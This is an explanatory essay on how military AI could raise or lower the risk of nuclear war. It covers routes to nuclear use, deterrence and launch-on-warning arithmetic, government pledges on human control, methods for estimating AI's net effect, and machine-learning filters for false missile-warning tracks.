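# Does Advanced AI Raise or Lower the Risk of Nuclear War?

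## How a nuclear war could start and where AI enters

A nuclear war is a war in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons. The only wartime use so far was the United States' bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The other four are India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never declared its arsenal. Together the nine hold about 12,100 warheads, roughly 3,800 of them deployed, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*.

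Several of these states are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in their armed forces. AI could lower the risk of nuclear war, for example by helping officers recognize a false alarm. It could also raise the risk, for example by helping one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines. How much either effect matters depends on how a nuclear war would begin, and it could begin in more than one way.

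### Four routes to nuclear war

A government might deliberately launch a nuclear attack without facing an imminent one, because its leaders judge that striking would do them more good than harm, perhaps because they believe they can destroy the opponent's weapons before they can be launched.

A crisis or a conventional war could also escalate into a nuclear war that nobody wanted at the start. The losing side may use a nuclear weapon to prevent its defeat. Or ordinary bombs and missiles may hit a radar, command post or missile base that also serves the nuclear forces, and the state under attack may be unable to tell whether its opponent is trying to disarm it. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, raises this danger in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He worries that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear-related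 sites under AI-made targeting plans, and he cites India's conduct in its 2025 war with Pakistan as a precedent for attacks on such sites.

Leaders might also retaliate against an attack that is not happening. Warning systems have reported missiles that did not exist, several times because of technical failures. Such a report could start a war only if someone believed it and acted before the absence of explosions showed it was false.

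The last route is unauthorized or accidental use, in which an officer launches without permission, an intruder gets into the launch system, or a weapon goes off because of a fault. States guard against this with codes, locks and rules that require two people to act together.

One of these routes can make another more likely. Officers who would dismiss a strange radar return in peacetime may take it seriously during a war. So AI that makes conventional wars faster or more frequent could raise the chance that a false alarm leads to nuclear war, even if nobody connects that AI to a warning system.

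### Deterrence and the pressure to go first

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response whose harm to the attacker would outweigh anything it could gain. The threat depends on having weapons that would survive the attack, so nuclear states work hard to maintain a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. They hide missiles in submarines, move them on trucks, and bury them in hardened silos. A state planning a counterforce attack, meaning one aimed at an opponent's nuclear forces, tries to overcome all of these measures.

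Strategists describe a situation as having crisis stability when neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. A little arithmetic shows what this depends on. Suppose a leader thinks the other side will strike first with probability *p*. Let *L* be the damage from being struck first, and *R* the damage from whatever retaliation would still arrive if the leader struck first instead. Waiting costs *pL* on average and striking costs *R*, so striking looks better only if

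*p* > *R* / *L*.

If the opponent's second strike is secure, *R* is nearly as large as *L*. If *R* were 90 percent of *L* (an invented number, like the others here), the leader would have to be more than 90 percent sure of an attack before going first made sense. If better counterforce halved the surviving retaliation, the threshold would fall to 45 percent. This calculation ignores the people killed on the other side, and no real leader knows *R* with any confidence. AI could change both *R* and *p*, the leader's estimate of how likely the other side is to attack. Better tracking of hidden forces would lower *R*, while intelligence and warning systems affect *p*.

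A state that fears losing its weapons on the ground may adopt launch on warning, which means launching its retaliation when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. This protects missiles in silos, whose locations the opponent knows, but the state must decide whether to launch based on sensor data alone. Submarines at sea do not need launch on warning because an attacker cannot readily find them.

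The United States has long kept the ability to launch on warning while saying that it does not rely on it. An official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm an attack by actual detonations before retaliating. China has traditionally planned to absorb a strike and retaliate later, but the US Defense Department reported in December 2025 that China was moving toward launch on warning. If that is right, a third large arsenal will depend on the quality of its early warning system, the satellites, radars and ground systems that detect and report missile launches.

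A leader would have little time to decide whether to launch missiles before an incoming attack lands. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose, for illustration, that detection takes 2 minutes, that assessing the data and gathering the leader's advisers takes 8, and that land-based missiles need 5 minutes between the decision and the launch (the figure usually reported for American ones). That leaves 15 minutes at most to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, but the same steps take 15 even before adding any time to decide. The leader would have to skip some of them or wait until after the attack to respond.

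### From sensor to order

Leaders use nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems to receive warnings, make decisions and send orders. The American system is the best documented, and its work has four stages.

Satellites first detect the heat of a rising missile, and ground radars pick it up later in its flight. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that these systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators then interpret the result. Machine learning could reduce false tracks, in which a system processes a sensor detection of something else as a possible missile. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software of this kind for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile.

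The next step is assessment, in which officers ask whether independent sensors agree, whether the equipment is working, and whether an attack makes sense given what else is going on. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi distinguishes between detecting a launch, which AI may do well, and judging whether the launch is a threat, which takes political and military context that an AI system may not have. For example, a missile test and the first launch of a war can look alike in satellite data for the first few minutes.

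The decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to a national leader, and in the United States to the president alone. AI can influence that decision without being given authority over it, through decision-support software, which assembles information or options for the human who decides. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) starts from the possibility that language models may shape the assessments and options presented to leaders who remain formally in charge. The Arms Control Association editorial adds the danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Slovic and Lin (2026) also focus on psychology. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they argue that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during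 a crisis.

Finally, an order goes out with codes that let the crews confirm it is genuine, and the crews launch. Governments have been firmest about keeping AI out of this stage and the decision that precedes it, but strategists still debate automated retaliation, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) do in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*.

### How far adoption has gone

The Arms Control Association editorial, from September 2026, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to build AI into both their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) gives a calmer picture of the Pentagon, saying that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" there to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp add that work on nuclear AI continued, and give cybersecurity for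 NC3 as an example.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a low priority within a very large AI effort can still progress steadily. For the United States, Scharre and Depp's account better fits the known examples, which are a cybersecurity effort, software in development to reduce false tracks, and a plan to combine sensor data. None of these puts AI in charge of a nuclear decision. There is much less evidence about Russia and China, too little to be confident either way.

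*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), a CNAS article by Scharre and Depp, argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient, if militaries used it well.

Most military AI is outside nuclear systems, but some of it still affects them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the uses that could influence how leaders read a warning or an adversary's intentions. An analyst's AI tool with no link to any launch system could still produce the report that persuades a president an attack is coming. AI used in cyber operations can help intruders get into a warning network or help defenders keep them out. AI used in research could improve the sensors that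 find submarines.

Conventional forces have adopted AI quickly. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used it to analyze intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster. Agahi connects this speed with an American attack that hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on February 28. Over 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Agahi treats the strike as a warning about acting on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. This case doesn't show how often AI causes such errors, and people also make targeting mistakes without it. But in a war between two nuclear states, acting on AI assessments without proper checks could lead one side to hit the wrong command post with a missile.

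### What governments have promised about human control

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

| State | Statement | Occasion |
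|---|---|---|
| United States | Will keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Report to the NPT review conference, May 2026, restating a 2022 policy |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field | Report to the NPT review conference, 2026 |
| China | Affirmed, with the United States, human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 |
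| United Kingdom | Will maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons, whatever AI its strategic systems use | Defense AI strategy, June 2022 |
| France | Will maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022 |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 |
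| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI |

The American and French statements cover *informing* a decision to use nuclear weapons as well as making it, so they also apply to warning and assessment. The statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024 covers only the decision itself. A state could comply with it even if AI produced all the information on which the human based that decision. Even the broader wording calls for a human at each step but does little to specify how much that person must understand or check.

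The governments also lack shared definitions. Since 2012, the US Defense Department has counted a human as "in the loop" when a weapon needs an operator to select the target and authorize the attack. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the system does not need the human's approval to proceed. Other states have not adopted these terms for nuclear weapons, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Pakistan endorses the phrase "meaningful human control," but Russia has opposed using it in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it.

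The Nuclear Threat Initiative raises the harder objection that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that leaders need AI to keep up. This seems right, because the promises address a machine that launches on its own fairly directly but do much less about a misinformed or hurried human, who could start a nuclear war over a false alarm or in an escalating crisis while keeping every promise in the table.

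The newest US–China understanding does not close the gap. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding covers all such decisions, not just nuclear ones, but it calls only for human involvement, which is weaker than human control. Neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

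### Nuclear diplomacy in late 2026

AI is arriving as older restraints on nuclear weapons are ending. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The treaty and its inspection rights expired on February 5, 2026. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the two largest arsenals are now without a cap for the first time in more than half a century, and puts China's growing arsenal at more than 600 warheads. Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits, and no negotiations on a replacement are under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

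Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19. They repeated the old statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no time frame and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

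A less publicized agreement from September may prove more useful. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A working line would let one side ask about a strange signal before acting on it, or explain a malfunction before the other side responded.

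## How to estimate AI's net effect on nuclear risk

AI's net effect on nuclear risk is the total change it causes in the risk of nuclear war, compared with the same world without that AI. Nobody can measure it, because nuclear wars are too rare to count and nobody can observe the world without the AI. An analyst can instead split the risk into parts, estimate how AI changes each part, and add up the results. The total will be rough, but working through the parts shows which disagreements matter.

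### Choosing the comparison

Chernavskikh and Palayer, in a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), write that AI's effect on nuclear risk depends on the type of AI and on where, how and for what purpose a military uses it. They distinguish between AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), AI in the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons (such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone), and AI in conventional forces. An estimate that leaves out conventional forces can miss a large part of the risk. For example, Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes an AI with authority to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that also support the victim's nuclear forces.

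The effect also depends on who has the AI. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) that a dominant power that improves its nuclear forces with AI may weaken a rival's deterrent, while a weaker power that does the same may restore the balance. So an estimate that assumes only the United States adopts AI will differ from one that assumes Russia and China do too, and neither is much help in estimating the effect on India and Pakistan.

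To estimate AI's effect, the world with AI should be compared with one that lacks it but is otherwise the same. In that world, militaries would still launch better satellites and build faster missiles. Tracking a truck-mounted missile takes drones and communications links as well as algorithms, so AI is responsible only for what the other equipment could not have done without it. Similarly, AI warning software should be compared with a tired officer using older software rather than with a perfect warning system.

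Finally, the estimate needs to specify a time period. AI that is unreliable in its first years of service may, ten years later, be safer than the people it assists, so a single figure would not accurately describe either period.

### Adding up the routes

For each of the four routes to nuclear war (false alarm, escalation, deliberate attack, and unauthorized or accidental use), let *r* be the number of triggering events in an average year and *q* the chance that one such event leads to nuclear use. As long as the numbers are small,

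yearly risk ≈ *r*₁*q*₁ + *r*₂*q*₂ + *r*₃*q*₃ + *r*₄*q*₄.

As an invented example, suppose a serious false alarm happens once every two years and one in 500 leads to nuclear use. False alarms then contribute 0.5 × 0.2 percent, or 0.1 percent a year, to the risk. If a dangerous crisis or war involving nuclear states begins once every five years and 3 percent of them end in nuclear use, escalation contributes 0.2 × 3 percent, or 0.6 percent a year. AI can change either factor. Better software might reduce the rate of false alarms (*r*) or help officers dismiss the ones that occur, which reduces the chance that one leads to nuclear use (*q*).

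The table shows a full case, again with invented numbers. In this example, AI halves the risk from false alarms and unauthorized use and doesn't change the risk from deliberate attack. The two columns on the right differ only in how AI affects the risk from escalation.

| Route | Without the AI (% a year) | With the AI, escalation up by a fifth | With the AI, escalation unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
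| False alarm | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Escalation | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Deliberate attack | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unauthorized or accidental use | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **1.02** | **0.90** |

A one-sixth rise in escalation is enough to cancel both improvements. Over twenty years, the chance of nuclear war is about 18.5 percent under one outcome and about 16.5 percent under the other.

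Small changes could combine to produce a rise of a fifth, for example if AI made crises 10 percent more frequent and each one 9 percent more dangerous. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses a longer chain for a related question, how smaller wars grow into wars between great powers. It multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers get involved on opposing sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that de-escalation fails. The product is very sensitive to small changes in how often de-escalation works. If de-escalation normally worked 95 percent of the time (another invented number) and AI lowered that to 94 percent, failures would go from 5 percent to 6 percent, and the whole product would rise by a fifth.

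The routes also affect each other. Suppose nuclear states are in a serious crisis 5 percent of the time, and a false alarm is then twenty times as dangerous as in peacetime. About half of the false-alarm risk would occur during crises. If AI increased the time spent in crisis from 5 to 6 percent, the false-alarm risk would rise by about 10 percent even if the warning system did not change. Kempkey and colleagues warn of this problem in their own models. Simply adding the risks gives too low a total when pathways reinforce one another, while a shared cause can lead an analyst to count the same risk twice.

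A single use of AI can lower the risk in one row of the table and raise it in another. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarizes experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave humans less control. Such automation could discourage a deliberate attack but also make it harder to stop a retaliation ordered by mistake.

### Where the baseline comes from

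Nobody knows the true yearly risk of nuclear war. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists forecasts from the fall of 2022, when Russia's war in Ukraine had raised fears of nuclear use. They ranged from 1.6 to 17 percent, partly because they covered different events and periods. But forecasters also disagreed about the same event. In early October, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16 percent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months. Six weeks later, Good Judgment, another group, gave 5 percent.

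This uncertainty matters less than it seems for the direction of the net effect. If every row in the table were ten times larger or smaller, AI would still raise the total risk by a relative 2 percent in the bad case and lower it by 10 percent in the good one. The direction depends on each route's share of the total, and experts disagree about those shares too. Lin thinks nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to begin with a nuclear attack. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) guesses that accident is the most likely route. If false alarms contributed 0.6 percent and escalation 0.1 percent, the reverse of the table's figures, the AI that raised the risk to 1.02 percent would instead cut it to 0.67 percent.

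Lin's view seems the better starting point, since false alarms are most dangerous during a war or crisis. The disagreement is also partly about labels, because the 2015 essay counts misunderstandings between people as accidents, and many of those would happen during an escalating crisis.

### Errors that can reverse the answer

The number of channels through which AI raises or lowers the risk doesn't determine its net effect. In the worked case, AI improves two routes and worsens one, yet the risk goes up. Counting papers is also unreliable. Lin used a chatbot to search for work on AI and nuclear weapons published since 2022 and found the prevailing view to be mostly negative. But he had excluded articles by or about the US military and work on arms control and verification, which are likely to be more optimistic. Even a complete count would measure how much attention a danger has received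 rather than how large it is.

Qualitative verdicts cause a similar problem. Kempkey and colleagues warn that they use "highly likely" to describe the chance that a factor increases, not the size of the increase. A nearly certain increase of 1 percent matters less than an even chance of a 50 percent increase.

Another error is to leave out how the opponent will respond. Geist and Lohn (2018) argue in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that AI for finding missiles can be destabilizing if the other side merely believes it works. They see Russia's nuclear underwater drone, then called Status-6, as one response to American targeting and missile defenses. Russia was also investing again in large silo-based missiles, which would probably be useful only if launched during an attack. Responses can also lower the risk, since a state that learns to fool the tracking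 software may feel safe again.

Analysts also mix capabilities from different periods. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain. If states believe that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to start a war to stop a rival from getting it. That danger should be estimated separately from the effects of software that filters radar data today. But the fear of AGI can affect nuclear risk well before AGI exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race could speed up military automation and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. A near-term estimate should therefore include what states do because they expect AGI, but not what AGI itself could do.

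AI's net effect also depends on the size of the wars it makes more or less likely. Suppose that 0.8 percentage points of the 1.0 percent annual baseline come from limited wars that kill a million people, and 0.2 from general wars that kill 500 million. If AI cut the risk of limited war to 0.6 percent and raised the risk of general war to 0.3 percent, the total risk would fall to 0.9 percent, but expected deaths would rise by about half.

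Destructiveness also affects the probability. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a leader is indifferent about striking first when the prize for success equals

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the opponent's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is the cost of the attack itself. Ignoring *I*, a 10 percent chance of success requires a prize worth nine times *D*, and a 50 percent chance requires a prize worth only *D*. Real strikes would not divide so neatly into success and failure. Still, the formula shows why AI that limits the damage of a war could make starting one more attractive: halving *D* halves the prize a leader would need.

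### How the debate over stability developed

People connected AI with nuclear strategy almost as soon as the field existed. Geist and Lohn trace the link to Claude Shannon, who suggested in 1950 that programming a computer to play chess could lead to machines that make strategic decisions in simplified military operations. About a decade later, the strategist Herman Kahn described "doomsday machines" that would retaliate automatically, as an example of what not to do. By the late Cold War, both superpowers had their own projects. To secure its second strike, the Soviet Union reportedly considered fully automatic retaliation and then chose a system, Perimetr, that kept a human involved. The United States explored software that could threaten that second strike by turning reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles.

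The modern debate took shape after machine learning began to work well. In May and June 2017 RAND, an American research organization, held three workshops with 16, 19 and 15 participants to discuss the period up to 2040. Geist and Lohn report that participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could severely weaken strategic stability, but disagreed about how. They sort the views into three camps. "Complacents" thought the dangerous tasks, such as finding every mobile launcher, would be too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought AI might manage these tasks, or frighten rivals by seeming able to. "Subversionists" expected opponents to trick or hack the AI, which could reassure a state that wants to hide its missiles or encourage one that hopes to hide an attack. Geist and Lohn say their participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most engineers, so the workshops may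 have underrepresented the complacents.

They also describe how AI could help. Better warning would reduce the pressure that false alarms put on leaders, and better intelligence would make surprise attacks harder to prepare. But better intelligence would bring lasting stability only if rivals had roughly equal access to it, genuinely benign intentions, and good reason to trust their systems. These conditions are hard to meet, especially for the rivals who most need the help.

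SIPRI published a volume on the subject focused on Europe and America in 2019, followed by volumes on East and South Asia. In the final report, Boulanin and colleagues concluded that it was "too early to determine the net effect." They expected AI to be destabilizing where it widens a gap between rivals' forces, but not necessarily where the forces are already evenly matched. They found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, since political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. This is probably right, but AI can matter without being the sole trigger, because in the formula it multiplies risks that politics has created. When the report came out, Boulanin told SIPRI that nuclear-armed states had not been transparent about AI's role in their nuclear forces, which limits any outside estimate.

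The 2025 SIPRI paper is more pessimistic, but its scope is narrower. Chernavskikh and Palayer set out to explain how non-nuclear military AI could drive escalation, so they give much less attention to benefits. The two main dangers they find are AI decision support and autonomous conventional weapons that could attack nuclear forces. They also expect the most advanced states to keep survivable nuclear forces in the near term, while smaller arsenals such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. The average global risk could therefore stay nearly flat while the risk in South Asia rises.

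### Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses

Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, does not try to give one verdict for AI as a whole. He argues that governments should judge each use separately and in light of the country's nuclear posture. A state without silo-based missiles, for example, has less reason to launch on warning and so less to fear from a mistaken alert, with or without AI. In his view a use of AI carries less risk the more of these conditions it meets:

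- The stakes are low, so that a mistake does little harm.
- Companies are pursuing the same or a similar application, and the military can build on their experience.
- People have enough time to review the output, as they do when planning targets in advance but not when choosing them during an attack.
- There is a clear right answer to check the output against. An adversary's intentions fail this test.
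- The rest of the system can carry on competently if the AI fails.
- Someone can recognize the worst failures and correct them without relying on the AI.

Lin says the conditions have no common scale, so a government should look at how many are present rather than calculate a score. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets nearly all of them, while a system that combines all warning data and reports to a president whether an attack is under way fails most. Lin also says AI could help keep nuclear weapons away from the wrong people by flagging warning signs in personnel records and checking the identity of anyone who asks for access. These measures address the risk of unauthorized use, which is probably a small part of the total risk.

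These criteria are useful for catching errors in a state's own AI but less useful for anticipating an opponent's reaction. Lin suggests AI could help plan the best flight path for a cruise missile before a war. Planners would have time to review the result and could test it in simulation, so this use meets several of his conditions. But if the missile can reach an opponent's nuclear forces, a better flight path makes it a more effective counterforce weapon, and the opponent may respond by putting its forces on higher alert. Lin doubts that treaties could prevent such competition, because inspectors could not verify what a computer is doing.

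### Horowitz on trust and second-strike confidence

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, thinks there is not yet enough evidence to determine AI's net effect on nuclear risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he writes that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one."

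He first sets out the case for pessimism. Warning algorithms would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there are no real ones, and hackers might deceive them. Governments might then cut the number of officers who check the warnings. AI surveillance combined with accurate conventional weapons could threaten a state's ability to retaliate. Leaders might trust AI enough to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. A state that fears losing a conventional war fought at machine speed might adopt launch on warning or let commanders launch without further permission.

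Horowitz also answers each point. Militaries want their weapons to work, and leaders want to keep control of escalation, so it is unclear why they would fully automate warning. Faster detection could give a leader more time to think. A mobile missile that has been located can still move before a weapon reaches it. Uncrewed craft that stay out for months might make a country with a small arsenal more secure in its ability to retaliate. War plans already account for rapid conventional defeat. He admits that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits poorly with his claim that states will avoid them.

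He argues that both sides may be right at different times, because trust in a technology and its quality change at different speeds. Early on, people expect too much of it and stop looking for errors. He cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitoring a system did worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. After accidents and disappointments, trust can fall below what the technology's quality justifies, as when Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better designs. With experience, expectations and performance converge.

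Horowitz considers the early period of overconfidence the most dangerous, much as Geist and Lohn's workshop participants expected the greatest risk just after a new capability arrives. He also sees undertrust as a danger, since officers may ignore software that would have exposed a false alarm. But ignoring the software leaves the risk roughly where it would have been without the AI, unless the military has already retired the old system or dismissed the people who ran it. Overconfidence can raise the risk above that level.

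The three periods are a conceptual model, and Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies skip the cycle of hype and disappointment. Different states, and different uses within one state, could also be in different periods at the same time. A small amount of distrust might be useful in missile warning. Horowitz expects the most danger when enthusiasm is high enough for militaries to deploy an algorithm that still has reliability problems. Much faster or much slower progress could avoid that danger, but for surveillance that threatens second strikes, slower progress is safer.

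In Horowitz's account, a state's willingness to adopt risky AI depends mainly on how confident it is in its second strike. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to risk using unproven AI, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept an unreliable system because it is fast. This would help explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, and why North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. If one state's AI gets better at finding missiles, its rival becomes less confident and so more likely to adopt dangerous AI of its own, a feedback that Horowitz's model does not fully cover. Using AI safely in its own command system would not let the stronger state prevent this.

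Autocracies may face more pressure to automate, because autocrats often distrust their soldiers and automation could reduce the number of people able to refuse an order. People also disagree about the risk of accidents. Those who think nuclear war was avoided during the Cold War mostly through luck will see any added complexity as dangerous, while those who credit planning and training will think the risk manageable.

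Horowitz proposes confidence-building measures, which are less formal than treaties. States could promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions. They could also agree to share information about autonomous military systems, on the model of the 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid dangerous encounters. He expects the states least confident in their second-strike capability to be the least willing to sign the promise on human control, because an automatic response is most useful to a government that fears it won't survive long enough to order one.

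## Telling real missile launches from false alarms

Missile warning is probably the part of nuclear command where AI is furthest along. Participants in workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that nuclear command systems already contain some AI, mainly for early warning and signal processing. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, wants the president alone to decide on nuclear use but expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" to warning and detection. But Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a model could itself raise a false alarm.

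### From heat to a track

A large missile burns its engines for a few minutes, and the exhaust plume shines brightly in infrared light. American satellites watch for plumes from about 22,000 miles up, in an orbit that keeps each satellite over the same part of the Earth. Their sensors pick out the heat against the Earth's background, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The first generation of satellites, the Defense Support Program, began launching in 1970, and the Space Force retired the program's last two satellites in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Each satellite in its successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), has two sensors. One scans the Earth continuously and the other looks closely at chosen areas, according to a Department of Defense description. Both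 send raw measurements to the ground for computers to process.

Per square meter, a missile's plume is far brighter than sunlit ground, but a satellite's sensor cannot distinguish an area that small. In an example from the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008), one pixel covers half a kilometer on each side, so the plume has to compete with all the sunlight reflected from that area. Clouds near the edge of the Earth's disk can look much brighter still when the sun, the Earth and the satellite line up, and the blog suggested that this alignment, together with the wrong weather, could produce a false alarm. Older satellites also sometimes mistook an oil derrick's flare or a fighter's afterburner for a launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Watch, High and Low*.

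Movement helps to distinguish missiles from false alarms. Software links successive detections into a track, which gives an object's position and speed at each moment. A missile accelerates along a curve, unlike a forest fire, which stays in place. SBIRS can use a good track to work out the missile's type, its speed when the engines stop and its likely point of impact, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*. Once the engines stop, there is no plume to detect, so radars on the ground follow the missile. Radars also pick up irrelevant objects, and a Missile Defense Agency research award, listed on the contracts site Inknowvation, paid for machine-learning software to screen them out.

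The US military's rules for missile warning are partly public. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. The instruction divides warning into detection (finding a launch amid noise such as aurora and solar glare), discrimination (judging whether the launch threatens the United States or its interests) and notification. Operators can adjust how readily the system reports an event, and a more sensitive setting detects fainter launches but also picks up more glare. According to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated."

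### A filter for false tracks

A classifier can improve that trade-off. Engineers collect past tracks already identified as missiles or something else, and reduce each one to measurable features such as speed, altitude and shape. Training adjusts the software until its answers match the known ones. The software then scores each new track and treats any below a cutoff as false. Agahi describes a further check, which compares a suspected launch's infrared (heat) signature with those of known missiles. A missile's brightness changes as one stage burns out and the next ignites, a pattern that an oil flare would be unlikely to produce.

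The best-documented example is the Northrop Grumman software for SBIRS. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The software assesses dozens of features in real time. In a study of more than 100,000 tracks, it could have removed 80 percent of the false alarms without discarding a real event. That would leave about 240 false alarms for every real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page gives a reduction of 70 percent, which would leave about 360.

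These numbers are all rougher than they look. 6,500 events and a ratio of 1,200 to one imply only about five real launches a month, yet Hayes gives 6 to 20 missiles as typical for a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that processes the satellite data. The two figures presumably count different things. The perfect record on real events is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the test tracks had the same mix as everyday work, 100,000 of them would include only about 83 real launches, and a filter that misses 3 percent of launches would still have about an 8 percent chance of catching them all. The study may well have used a higher share of real launches, but Sodders gives no breakdown.

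It is unclear whether the software ever entered service. The Space Force expected to accept it by the end of March 2025, and Reim also reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would start that year. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop appears to have announced that operational use began.

Space Operations Command announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron had accepted a different product into service on September 23, 2025. It is new processing software for FORGE, which is replacing the ground system built for SBIRS. SciTec, which makes the software, says it uses AI and machine learning "throughout the stack." FORGE should begin supporting the squadron responsible for round-the-clock warning by early 2027, according to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. So American operators already use some AI to process warning data, but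 the 80 percent figure comes from a test of another program.

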